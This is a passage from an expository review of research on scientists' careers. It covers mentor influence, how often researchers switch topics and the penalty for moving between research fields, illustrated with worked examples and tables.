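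Measuring many traits does not guarantee a solution either. Shalizi and Thomas discuss work by Aral and colleagues (2009) on how users of an instant-messaging system took up a new online service. Aral and colleagues matched users on 46 characteristics, but if an unmeasured trait affected both people's friendships and their interest in the service, its effect could still look like influence. Weighting has the same limitation, since it balances only recorded traits.

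Influence can still be estimated if researchers observe all the relevant traits that lead people to form ties. The idea of partially deliberate matching implies that they can do so for postdocs, because only a few traits are relevant. Shalizi and Thomas point out that, at present, judging whether a particular case meets this condition requires knowledge of the subject rather than statistical technique. The qualitative evidence that Liu and colleagues used alongside their models is therefore unusually important. Scientists' accounts of how they choose laboratories can reveal whether patenting ever comes up, but people may forget what attracted them or prefer to say that it was the science.

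The two statistical methods also support each other to some extent, because they fail for different reasons. A hidden taste for commercial work would distort the weighted comparison, but it would distort the instrumental one only if it were related to the instrument. An influence appeared with both methods, so explaining it away would take either one flaw that affects both or two separate flaws that bias the results in the same direction.

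### A mentor assigned at random

Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence in career choice*, removed the doubt about the second premise by assigning mentors at random. In their field experiment, each student in an entrepreneurship class got a mentor who either was or was not an entrepreneur. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to go on to entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents were not entrepreneurs.

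According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes experiments in innovation policy, the students became more likely to join an early-stage company, but no more likely to found one. The effect was stronger for students who had two mentors during the course instead of one.

A short period with a mentor can change what people do next, at least when the change is fairly easy to make. These students had signed up for a class on entrepreneurship, and many may have needed only a little encouragement or an introduction to join someone else's company. A scientist who stays on a mentor's topic for twenty years makes that choice many times, often after the mentor is no longer involved.

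### Supervisors who founded companies

A supervisor's commercial work can also affect students in ways other than imitation. Maria Roche (2023), in *Academic Entrepreneurship*, studied doctoral students in computing, engineering and the life sciences at an elite US university between 2001 and 2017. Students whose supervisors had turned to entrepreneurship published less, both during the doctorate and in the long run. They were also less likely to become professors and more likely to join consulting firms when they graduated.

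Students of professors who founded a company at some point averaged 0.34 patents during the doctorate, compared with 0.22 for all students. This may be because those professors had always run laboratories that produce patents, rather than because students copied their supervisors. Roche's *Supplementary Appendix for Academic Entrepreneurship* therefore compares students of the same professor, in a sample of 2,536 students and 434 professors. Those exposed to their professor's entrepreneurship published roughly a fifth less than the others, and the rise in their patents was too small to distinguish from chance.

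This doesn't contradict the findings on biomedical scientists. The professors' patenting had been increasing for several years before they founded their companies, so their earlier students had also seen a good deal of it, and comparing earlier with later students would miss anything both groups learned from it. Roche also counted patents during the doctorate, when students have little say over what the laboratory files. The estimate for patents is also too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase.

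The drop in publications was larger for students with longer exposure: about 14% for one or two years (not statistically significant), 26% for three or four, and 39% for five or more. Influence may build up with time, but this pattern could also arise because slow students publish less under any supervisor. A doctorate at this university took five years on average, so the group with the longest exposure excludes everyone who finished quickly.

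Roche also checked whether founders attracted different students. Across some 330,000 possible pairings of students and professors, professors who had recently founded a company were not significantly more or less likely to be matched with students who had better grades, higher test scores or previous jobs. They supervised slightly fewer US citizens. These checks suggest that founders' students were similar in ability to other students, but they don't measure whether a student already wanted a career outside universities.

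Roche thinks the most likely explanation is that students got less training, and considers a change in their research orientation less plausible. In an exit survey of 1,020 students, those supervised by a professor who had founded a company were six percentage points less likely to give that supervisor top marks for mentoring overall for each additional year they spent together. Students also rated these supervisors lower for availability, feedback and career support. The professors were publishing about 29% less five years after founding a company than in the year they founded it, which probably left fewer papers for students to co-author. A student in such a laboratory might end up in consulting because she had too few publications for an academic job, without having become interested in business.

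### Practices, styles and topics

The patenting study is good evidence that an apprenticeship of a few years can have a lasting effect. It fits the definition of imprinting, since the scientists kept patenting after leaving the place where they learned to do it. But a practice is easier to keep than a topic. A biologist can patent her results whether she studies malaria or muscle, so she gives up very little by continuing to patent, while continuing to study malaria leaves her less time for other topics.

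The method doesn't work for research topics either. It works for patenting because postdocs supposedly don't choose a laboratory for its patents, but a laboratory's subject is one of their main reasons for choosing it. Fellows may likewise choose a mentor for the mentor's research agenda.

A study of narrower topics might work. A postdoc who chooses a laboratory for its general subject and its city may be given a particular protein to study because the person working on it has just left. She didn't choose the protein, so her later papers on it would be much better evidence of path dependence than her later papers on the general subject.

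Postdocs might patent like their supervisors partly because they keep working on the same topics. A postdoc who continues to work on a promising drug target will probably have more to patent than one who moves to studying beetle evolution, even if their attitudes to commerce are identical. Adjusting for subject reduces this problem, but a broad category such as "immunology" includes both research that often leads to patents and research that rarely does.

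In *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2020) studied the direction of research, among other outcomes. They followed 3,075 male doctors who had interviewed between 1965 and 1975 for a training programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually lasted two years but sometimes three. About 63% of them attended. Compared with similar applicants who did not get in, attendees were twice as likely to take a research-focused position afterwards and much less likely to switch to purely clinical work later.

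The NIH doctors also acquired and kept a "translational" style of research, which connects laboratory findings with the treatment of patients. Azoulay and colleagues found that these doctors trained more people who became successful researchers, and that their style became a model for how other doctors learned research.

Selection is less of a concern here than usual because the programme counted as military service during the Vietnam War, so it attracted many doctors who would otherwise have had no interest in research. Anthony Fauci, who later directed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said he went there because he "didn't have any choice". But the draft affected only who applied, and the NIH still decided whom to accept, officially on intellectual attainment and demonstrated interest in research. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, but if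 interviewers favoured applicants for an enthusiasm that the application cards didn't record, that enthusiasm explains some of the apparent effect on careers.

A translational style is closer to a research agenda than patenting is, but still much broader than a topic, since one doctor can apply it to HIV and another to heart disease. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH in the programme's early years, thought it important that trainees choose their own problems instead of serving their supervisors' research. Where laboratories allowed this, the doctors could learn a lasting way of working without being tied to a supervisor's topic.

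## How often physicists and computer scientists change topic

Researchers have studied how common lifelong specialisation is by following scientists from their first papers to their last. Much of this work uses the journals of the American Physical Society, because their records go back more than a century and for decades authors labelled their papers with codes from a detailed classification of physics. Few of the productive physicists in these records kept to a single topic, but most stayed within the same broad area.

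Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, used shared references rather than the codes to define topics. They linked any two of a physicist's papers that had at least one reference in common and then, like Xing and colleagues, used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked papers. They counted each cluster of three or more papers as a topic. Papers in the same cluster also tended to share codes, so the clusters seem to represent real subjects.

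The algorithm chooses the division with the highest modularity, $Q$, which compares the links inside clusters with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the total number of links, $L_c$ is the number inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends attached to its papers. The setting $\gamma$ controls how finely the algorithm divides the network. Suppose a physicist has written three papers on one subject and three on another. Each paper is linked to the other two on its subject, and one more link joins the two groups, for a total of seven. At the standard setting of $\gamma = 1$, splitting the papers into two clusters scores 0.36 and keeping them in one scores 0, so the algorithm finds two topics. At $\gamma = 0.2$, two clusters score 0.76 and one scores 0.80, so it finds only one topic.

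Zeng and colleagues studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each, using the standard setting. These physicists typically worked on about four topics, or three if clusters of fewer than six papers are left out. For half of them, the three largest topics made up over 70% of their papers. They also tried new things fairly regularly. Typically, about one paper in five shared no reference with any of the author's earlier papers.

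Only 1.4% of the authors in the records met the 50-paper requirement. However, the results were similar for 15,373 physicists with at least 20 papers, and the main conclusions also held for 9,818 computer scientists with at least 50.

### More switching, but shorter moves

Zeng and colleagues measured switching as the probability that two consecutive papers by the same scientist are on different topics. This measure doesn't show whether the scientist has left a topic for good. A physicist who alternates between topics A and B for six papers switches at every opportunity without abandoning A. If she instead writes three papers on A and then three on B, she leaves A for good but switches only once.

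Physicists who started their careers in the 1970s switched topics from one paper to the next more often than those who started two or three decades earlier, but they worked on about the same number of topics over careers of the same length. The earlier physicists tended to spend longer on one topic before moving to the next, while the later ones worked on several at once. The rise in switching is therefore weak evidence that first topics came to influence careers less. Larger teams may explain some of the rise, since a physicist who contributes to several groups' projects will often publish papers on different topics one after another.

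A 2025 study by Yang seems to show the opposite trend. It followed 1.4 million scientists between 1950 and 2020 and found that their switching scores declined, according to the review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). But these scores measure how far each paper moves from the author's earlier ones, so scientists could be switching more often while moving shorter distances.

*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023), by a separate team, Yang, Ke and colleagues, provides some support for this. In their data, physicists who began their careers in the late 1990s entered new areas about as often as those who began in the late 1980s, but chose areas closer to their previous work. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) also reports that scientists who repeatedly explore unfamiliar areas are becoming rarer and publish fewer papers.

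More recent data show little change in the breadth of individual scientists' topics. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled papers from six fields and, for each paper, compiled what one established author had published in the previous five years. Between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022, the breadth of these authors' topics rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to distinguish from no change. By 2023–2025 the estimated rise was 0.033, but it shrank to 0.017 when Nee and colleagues compared only each author's last ten works. Scientists may therefore look broader partly because they now publish more papers in five years.

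### Switching early and switching late

Physicists switch topics most often around the twentieth year of their careers. Zeng and colleagues found that the most productive tenth switched less than average during roughly the first 12 years and more than average afterwards. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage.

Specialising first and branching out later may help scientists' careers, which would fit the finding that successful students gradually move away from their supervisors' main topics. But these are correlations, and both halves of the pattern have other plausible explanations. A young physicist whose first project fails will probably publish little and look for another topic. A senior physicist with a large group will publish a lot, and papers from the group's different projects will appear in a mixed order, which counts as frequent switching.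 The main sample also leaves out anyone whose career ended before they had published 50 papers, so it can't show whether early switching drives people out of physics.

Yang and colleagues studied 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers and also found that those who more often explored new areas had fewer citations per paper. But physicists whose earlier papers had been cited a lot were less likely to enter a new area in their next paper. Among physicists with similar citation records in their first ten years, early exploration had almost no relationship with later citations.

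Success may therefore keep scientists on a topic. A student whose first topic goes well has a reason to write another paper on it, as in Arthur's model. Whether students stay with their first topic would then depend partly on luck, since an equally interested student whose topic went badly would be more likely to leave it.

Yang and colleagues also measured separately how often physicists changed topic and how far they moved. They counted a paper as exploratory if it covered at least one area missing from the author's previous five papers, and they measured the average distance between each paper and those five. Physicists who explored often usually also moved far. About 14% explored often but stayed close to their previous work, and Yang and colleagues call them "conservative adventurers".

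Their later papers received up to 19% more citations than those of physicists who explored rarely but moved far, and about 10% more than those of all other physicists. The pattern was similar in chemistry and biomedicine. It also fits Hill, Yin and colleagues' finding that researchers' papers have less impact the further they move from their previous work. However, Physics Today's *the impact of switching research fields* describes a study by Tao Jia and colleagues, which found that larger changes were associated with higher impact among scientists who changed topic.

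These comparisons don't show that a scientist would gain by copying the conservative adventurers. Yang and colleagues adjusted for past citations, output, starting year and first area, but a physicist with unusually good judgement might both find promising neighbouring topics and write better papers on them. Physicists also move between groups. Only 37% of the conservative adventurers in 2000 were still in that group in 2009, even though Yang and colleagues classified people by their whole record up to each date, which makes membership slow to change.

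### Which physicists change direction

A physicist's willingness to change topics also depends on what is happening in her field. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) studied 2,094 theorists in high-energy physics, the study of elementary particles and the forces between them. The Large Hadron Collider, the field's largest accelerator, began taking data around 2010 but found no particles beyond those existing theory predicted. Meanwhile, experiments in astrophysics were raising new questions.

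Gautheron sorted the vocabulary of the theorists' abstracts into 15 research areas and compared their work in 2000–2009 with their work in 2015–2019. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the shares of a physicist's work in area $k$ during the two periods, her change score is

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |y_k - x_k|.$$

For example, a physicist who goes from 60% neutrinos and 40% colliders to 30% neutrinos, 40% colliders and 30% dark matter has a score of 0.30. Half the theorists scored between 0.21 and 0.40, so a typical theorist redirected between a fifth and two fifths of her work. This is a considerable change, but most of her mix of areas stayed the same.

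The share of work on dark matter doubled, largely because physicists moved there from neighbouring parts of particle physics. Gautheron used the moves physicists made to estimate how hard it was to move between each pair of areas. This difficulty had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of experts in the old area who were not also experts in the new one, a simple measure of how much there was to learn. Physicists mostly adapted by choosing new opportunities for which they already had much of the necessary knowledge.

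Physicists whose knowledge covered more areas changed topic more. So did those whose collaborators had more varied knowledge than the physicists' own knowledge would predict, though to a smaller extent. Physicists with larger networks of collaborators changed less. Gautheron suggests that collaborators let physicists stay active in an area without investing much in it themselves. Collaborators with varied knowledge may also introduce them to new areas, and physicists did tend to move towards areas where more of their collaborators worked.

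Some of the link between varied knowledge and change may come from how the change score is calculated. A physicist who works only on colliders will score close to zero unless she starts working on something else, whereas a physicist active in six areas will see the share of her work in each shift a little by chance. Together, all the factors that Gautheron considered, including a physicist's main area, explained only 17% of the variation in change scores.

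After accounting for career length, Gautheron found no clear relationship between keeping the same affiliation throughout and how much physicists changed topic, which is further evidence that changing topics and changing jobs are separate. Older physicists changed less. Gautheron contrasts this with the result of Zeng and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. Switching in Zeng and colleagues' data declines after the twentieth year, and half of Gautheron's physicists had been publishing for at least 23 years by 2015.

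Gautheron included only people with at least five papers in each period, so anyone who left high-energy physics is missing. Those people moved furthest, so the typical change score would probably be higher if they were included.

### How well a first topic predicts a last one

Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the first eight papers of 14,715 physicists with their last eight. They measured the change in topics using 67 topics from the classification and the cosine-based distance described earlier. Most had changed little, and the number of physicists fell roughly exponentially as the amount of change increased. A few had replaced their topics completely.

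Jia and colleagues then shuffled the order of each physicist's papers and measured the change again. Large changes became much rarer, which shows that physicists' interests drift over time by more than the variety of their work alone would produce. When Jia and colleagues instead replaced the subjects of the papers with random ones, most physicists appeared to have changed a great deal. The actual drift is small because physicists usually move to related subjects.

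Physicists were also more likely to return to a recent subject than to one from the beginning of their careers. This is evidence against the idea that a first topic simply reinforces itself, as the first ball does in David's urn. Jia and colleagues tested a similar model, in which the chance of returning to a subject is proportional to the number of papers a physicist has already written on it. Under that model, physicists should return most often to their earliest subjects, which have had the most time to accumulate papers, but the opposite happened. However, a "subject" here is an exact combination of codes, so a physicist can leave one while staying on the same broader topic.

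Their own model represents a career as a random walk along a beach. Piles of shells of various sizes lie along it, and the scientist takes each step left or right at random. When she reaches a pile, she picks up one shell, which represents a paper. Topics change gradually along the beach, so nearby piles have similar topics. This simple process produces a spread of topic changes across careers close to the real one.

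In the model, a scientist's career is path dependent without any lock-in, because her starting point influences where she ends up but nothing pulls her back to it. She can only move one step at a time, and her typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about 10 places after 100 steps and 20 after 400. But the model's success doesn't prove that real careers work this way, because selection would also keep physicists near their first topics.

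Aleta, Meloni and colleagues (2019), in *Explore with caution*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same journals and nearly the same list of topics. They compared the topics of about 181,000 physicists in their first and last years of publishing. The most common result was a similarity below 0.1, meaning almost complete change, and the second most common was above 0.9. Physicists with careers shorter than about four years mostly kept their topics, while those with longer careers mostly changed them. Aleta and colleagues suspect that young physicists follow their supervisors' research and change direction after the doctorate.

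They attribute the disagreement to which physicists were included and how time was measured. Jia and colleagues required at least 16 papers and measured time in papers, whereas Aleta and colleagues also included people who published little and measured time in years. Another likely reason is that physicists often publish very few papers in a single year. Suppose a physicist publishes one paper a year, and each paper is equally likely to be on either of two topics throughout her career. Her first and last years will have a similarity of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, although her interests never change. Comparing her first eight papers with her last eight would usually give a similarity above 0.8.

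The answer also depends on how finely the topic map divides a field. A physicist might write ten papers, the first five about superconductors and the last five about magnetism. The superconductor papers cover, in order, vortices, vortices, thin films, vortices and thin films. The magnetism papers cover spin waves, memory devices, spin waves, memory devices and memory devices. All ten belong to condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids.

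| Grain of the map | Switches between consecutive papers | Distance between first five and last five papers |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter as one topic | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Superconductors and magnetism | 1 of 9 | 1 |
| Four narrower subjects | 7 of 9 | 1 |

On the broadest map, she stays on one topic for her whole career. On the middle map she changes topic completely once, and on the finest she changes topic with almost every paper.

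Aleta and colleagues found this difference in real careers when they replaced their detailed list with ten broad areas of physics. Most physicists were still active in the area where they had started, even if their specific topics had changed almost completely. This measure is lenient, because physicists counted as active in their original area if they used even one of its codes in the last year.

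A change in the classification can also make researchers appear to change topic. The code for experimental data on atoms and molecules disappeared in 1995, so everyone who worked on that topic had to start using other codes. This may help explain why its first authors seemed the most willing to explore.

*Mapping Research Trajectories* (Schäfermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2022) divided machine learning into 22 topics and traced about 1,000 leading authors across them. Authors often kept their focus for several years and then shifted gradually. However, the study averaged each author's topics over three years, which would make even an abrupt shift look gradual.

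A physicist's first topic predicts the broad area of their last work fairly well, but predicts the specific topic much less reliably. Among physicists who publish at least 16 papers, the early papers taken together are a reasonable guide to the late ones, but work from the first year alone is a poor guide to work from the last year if the career continues beyond the doctorate.

These records don't show how often scientists leave their dissertation topic, because a physicist's first paper in these journals may be about something else. They also omit the largest changes of topic. A physicist who switches to biology and stops publishing in physics journals appears to have ended her career on her last physics topic, which makes first topics look more predictive than they are.

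These studies also don't separate the influence of a first topic from selection. In their review *Research topic choice*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy list the barriers to entering or switching topics among the unsettled research questions.

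## The cost of changing direction

Physicists mostly make short moves between related topics. They may prefer neighbouring topics, but longer moves may also carry a larger penalty. Hill, Yin and colleagues looked for such a penalty across 154 fields in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), comparing papers close to their authors' earlier work with papers further from it.

Hill and colleagues measured how far each paper was from what its authors had published in the previous three years, using the journal-based calculation described earlier, and averaged the distance over the team. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited from its field and year. Among more than 25 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4% of those closest to their authors' recent work were hits, compared with 2.2% of the most distant, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*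 (2025). Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty. Average citation rank also fell, from the 58th percentile for papers with the smallest pivots to the 36th for those with the largest.

Three papers about COVID-19 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had studied other coronaviruses and bat viruses had a pivot of 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. One who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines had a pivot of 0.51 for a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine. One who had modelled patterns of crime had a pivot of 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. The last figure may overstate how much that researcher had to learn, because one of their earlier papers was about viral processes on networks.

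A typical paper has a pivot of about 0.5, compared with 0.7 for a paper that takes its author into a new broad field. Hill and colleagues estimate that an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers a paper's chance of being a hit by about two percentage points, or 40%.

Counting only published papers also understates the penalty for changing direction. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but only two thirds of those with the largest pivots did. If the same were true of the papers above, only about 1.5% of the most distant work would be hits once unpublished papers were counted.

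The penalty grew over the five decades, becoming steeper in 88% of fields. The burden of knowledge would predict this increase. Benjamin Jones, who proposed that idea, co-wrote the study. But journals and citation habits also changed a great deal over the period.

### Comparing researchers with themselves

Researchers who change direction often may write less-cited papers whatever the topic, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. The papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were hits about 2.1 percentage points more often than their average paper, and the most distant ones about 1.8 points less often. This 3.9-point gap is three quarters of the gap across all papers, so differences between researchers explain only part of the penalty.

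A researcher's close and distant papers can still differ in ways other than topic. A statistician might spend two years on a paper in her own field and two afternoons helping a surgeon with one, and the surgeon's paper would count as one of her pivots. Researchers may also try something new because their usual work is going badly. To get around these problems, Hill and colleagues looked for events that pushed researchers to change topics.

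### When a journal retracts a paper

When a journal retracts a paper as unreliable, researchers who were building on it have a reason to change direction. Hill and colleagues identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but hadn't written it. They compared this group with 162,793 researchers who had published at a similar rate and cited other papers from the same journals and years.

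After the retraction, the affected researchers' pivots grew by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.4 points. Both changes were larger for those who had cited the retracted paper more than once. Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern among psychologists who had repeatedly cited studies whose results other researchers later failed to reproduce.

| Researchers affected | Number | Change in pivot size | Change in chance of a hit | Implied effect of a pivot of 1 instead of 0 |
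|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 points | −16 points |
| Cited a retracted paper at least twice | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 points | −19 points |
| Repeatedly cited a psychology study that failed to replicate | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 points | −112 points |

The last column divides the change in hits by the change in pivot size, as in the invented example of postdocs in two cities. This gives the effect of pivoting only if the event had no effect on researchers' later papers except through the pivot.

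The size of the estimates suggests that it did. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person without any such event, the chance of a hit was 5.3 percentage points lower with a pivot of 1 than with a pivot of 0. At that rate, an extra 0.025 of pivot should lower the chance by 0.13 points, about a third of the fall that followed retractions. The psychology estimate can't be literally true, because a chance can't fall by 112 points, and it is so imprecise that the true effect could be as small as the effect without such an event.

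A retraction can lower the impact of later papers even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose a biologist has spent three years on a protein that a retracted paper linked to cancer. If she keeps studying the protein, her next papers will probably attract fewer readers because the link has lost its support. She would have barely pivoted, but she would still contribute to the drop in hit papers.

The forced moves may also really have been worse than ordinary ones. Researchers who move by choice often have a promising idea or an invitation from a colleague, whereas those whose topic has collapsed have to take what is available. In that case, the ordinary comparison would understate the harm of being forced to move. The retraction data can't separate these explanations. An event that removed a topic's support but left its results intact, such as a funding cut, would be a better test.

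Retractions may also reduce citations to papers that the affected researchers had already written, which would make the later decline look smaller than it was. To address this, Hill and colleagues counted only the citations each paper received in its first two years, and the fall in hits grew from 0.4 to 0.7 points. But this method doesn't correct for the effect of retractions on citations to new papers on a discredited topic.

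### Moving to COVID-19

The pandemic drew researchers to a new topic rather than forcing them out of an old one. Hill and colleagues compared about 83,000 COVID-19 papers from 2020 with 2.63 million other papers from that year. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the less impact their COVID-19 papers had.

The penalty also appeared among papers that the same person published in 2020, some on COVID-19 and some not. But it was less widespread for COVID-19 papers, where larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 60% of fields, compared with 90% for other papers that year.

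These papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues rated each one by how often its journal had published hits. The result therefore shows where newcomers managed to publish, and their papers may have been more or less useful than those ratings imply. Many of the newcomers also had only months to learn the subject, so the pandemic is a poor guide to the penalty for a planned move.

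### Objections to the penalty

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) lists the concerns of The Unjournal's evaluator, who examined an earlier version of the study. The concerns include the use of journals instead of fields, the timing of rewards, changes in what journals want, and benefits of pivoting that the study may have missed. Hill and colleagues have good answers to some of these.

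A penalty remained when 154 fields replaced some 40,000 journals, although on that coarser scale only 5% of papers had a pivot above 0.5. The penalty was also similar for citations over two, five or ten years. Distant work therefore doesn't seem to catch up within a decade, though a few papers may catch up later.

Journals' preferences are harder to rule out. Editors may distrust newcomers to a topic, and readers may overlook papers by people they don't know. When Hill and colleagues compared only papers by the same person in the same journal, the penalty shrank by 26%, so most of it must come from something other than which journal accepts the work.

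This check also makes reputation a less likely explanation, because readers of the same journal see the same author's name. It works better for a specialist journal than for a general one, whose readers may know an author's work on cells but not her work on climate. The comparison will understate the penalty if editors demand more of newcomers, because the distant papers they accept will be unusually good.

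*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that editors are the main cause. Journals and reviewers favoured some kinds of interdisciplinary work and disfavoured others, but the associations were modest. However, interdisciplinary work differs from pivoting, since a physicist who moves into cell biology can write a conventional cell biology paper.

The most serious objection is that citation counts can miss benefits to other people. Papers with large pivots tend to cite journals that are rarely cited together, so they may bring a field ideas that others later develop. A researcher who introduces a useful method might receive few citations herself while many people benefit. Hill and colleagues looked for one such benefit and found that later patents were less likely to cite high-pivot papers, but plenty of useful science never appears in a patent.

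The journal-based measure also works badly in parts of computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. Databases often treat each year's conference as a new journal, so someone who attends the same one every year can appear to be pivoting. Hill and colleagues think this may be why three smaller computing fields showed no penalty. The larger computing fields did show one, but the estimate of its size is probably less reliable for machine learning than for biology.

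### Whether help reduces the cost

Hill and colleagues found that the penalty for changing topics persisted in larger teams and in teams with new co-authors, even though these teams wrote more successful papers and could include people who already knew the new topic. It also persisted with and without grant funding. Help of this kind seems to raise a paper's impact however far the researchers have moved from their earlier work, without removing the disadvantage of a larger move.

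Dashun Wang, who co-wrote the study, told Physics World that researchers who move should anchor their new work in the conventions of their old field or the new one. The study offers little support for this advice. Among papers that combined ideas in about equally conventional ways, the penalty for moving was almost as large as it was overall. Once Hill and colleagues accounted for a paper's pivot, its conventionality predicted almost nothing about its impact.

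Wang also suggested that institutions give researchers protected time and pair them with established scholars in the new field. Evidence from doctoral admissions gives some support for the pairing. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, the penalty for applying outside one's previous discipline was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender who published in the new discipline. That estimate is uncertain and wasn't statistically significant with the main measure of distance. Applicants with such recommenders may also have prepared better for the move.

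### Moving early and moving late

Hill and colleagues found a penalty for changing topic even in the first three years after a researcher's first paper. This penalty may therefore discourage young researchers from leaving their first topic, as well as those who have specialised for decades.

The estimated penalty for pivoting grows by about 1.6% per year of career. A pivot of 1 instead of 0 is associated with a 6.4-point lower chance of a hit at the start of a career and an 8.5-point lower chance after 20 years. This increase is fairly small, and it comes from comparing different people.

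Comparisons within the same person give the opposite order. Among researchers who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, Hill and colleagues found a penalty of 5.0 points in years one to three, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points after that. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the penalty shrinks, but they don't suggest that it grows. Researchers with five papers so soon after their first are also unusual, so the early figure may not apply to a typical student.

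The doctoral admissions data are more informative about people who have hardly published. They cover 171,347 applications to one large US research university between 2013 and 2023, and 38.5% of the applicants were changing subject. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other characteristics, a pivot of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

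Students who did change subject took longer to finish. At any given time, those who had made a change of average size were about 11% less likely to graduate than comparable students who had not changed. But there was no significant difference in how many papers they published or how often others cited them. Changing subject at this stage therefore seems mainly to delay graduation. The comparison may understate the disadvantages, though, because a committee wary of outsiders will admit only those who seem especially promising.

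### One paper or a lasting move

Hill and colleagues measured the pivot penalty for individual papers, comparing each one with the researcher's work from the previous three years. A researcher who moves to a new topic and stays there therefore stops counting as a newcomer after about three years. Her first papers on the topic may do badly and her later ones very well, but an average over all papers at a given distance from earlier work can't show whether the move was worthwhile.

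Suppose a researcher writes four papers a year, each with a 6% chance of being a hit. If she moves to a more promising topic, that chance falls to 3% for three years and then rises to 8%. She loses 0.36 expected hits over the first three years and gains 0.08 a year after that, so she breaks even seven and a half years after the move. If the new topic were only as good as the old one, she would never make up the loss.

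The pivot penalty also leaves out papers that a researcher never writes. Someone who spends a year learning a new technique and publishes nothing has lost a year of output to the switch, but that year has no effect on the citations of her other papers. A lasting move could therefore set a researcher back more or less than the penalty suggests. Staying in the same area also sets researchers back when a field changes quickly, as it did for some machine learning researchers after the deep learning breakthrough of 2012.

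### The price in grant money

Another way to measure how hard it is for scientists to change topics is by how much funding it takes to persuade them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this from NIH grant applications. Most NIH grants are open to any suitable project, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a particular subject and invites applications. A scientist deciding whether to apply must weigh the money against how far she would have to move from her current research.

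Myers used text-comparison software to measure how similar each invitation was to each scientist's past papers. There were about 140,000 potential applicants and some 20 million pairs of scientists and invitations, and only about one pair in 1,800 resulted in an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity and on the money available.

Larger sums also attract more competitors, which makes applying less worthwhile. Ignoring this would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore predicted every scientist's chance of applying, added up the other scientists' chances to estimate the competition each one could expect, and included that estimate in the model. In one version of the model, this raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

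Similarity still mattered far more. In the same version, one standard deviation more similarity raised the chance of applying by 0.175 percentage points, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 0.041 points. If $V$ is the value of applying, $s$ the similarity and $p$ the money available, the price of a small change of direction is

$$\frac{\partial V/\partial s}{\partial V/\partial p},$$

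which is how much extra money would make up for losing one unit of similarity.

Myers concluded that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year in the abstract of a 2018 version, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

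Even a large increase in funding produces only a small change of direction. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project, while testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be a project of average similarity. It would take a fourfold increase in expected funding to make the HIV-equivalent project as attractive as the dengue one.

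In practice, the NIH offers nothing like this. Its targeted grants were about 9% larger in their first year than comparable open ones, or 22% larger when Myers compared grants awarded to the same scientist. The NIH must therefore rely mostly on scientists who already work on similar topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to an invitation had roughly 100 times as much effect on scientists' responses as being at the 80th percentile.

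Myers's fourfold figure combines the cost of moving, $C$, with any preference for the old topic already included in $V_{old}$. Some of it is surely the cost of moving, since a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000 and a scientist's expertise may not transfer. But a scientist who prefers dengue would also want compensation for working on something else. The figure would also look high if scientists placed little value on extra grant money, which they can spend only on research.

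The choice of subjects may also inflate the estimate. NIH staff told Myers that they often used targeted grants to fill gaps in what the agency funded. If scientists had avoided those subjects because they were unpromising, some of the apparent cost of moving comes from the unattractive topic rather than the move itself.

Paying scientists to change direction can still be worthwhile for a funder. In the published paper, Myers found that the scientists who applied for targeted grants may be productive enough to more than offset the extra expense. The 2018 version more cautiously described the costs and benefits of targeted and open research as quite similar.

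### Whether AI tools make moving cheaper

The papers Hill and colleagues studied date from 2020 or earlier, before researchers could ask a language model to explain an unfamiliar literature or write code for a new kind of experiment. Such tools could make changing topics much easier, but they also help researchers who stay with their topic.

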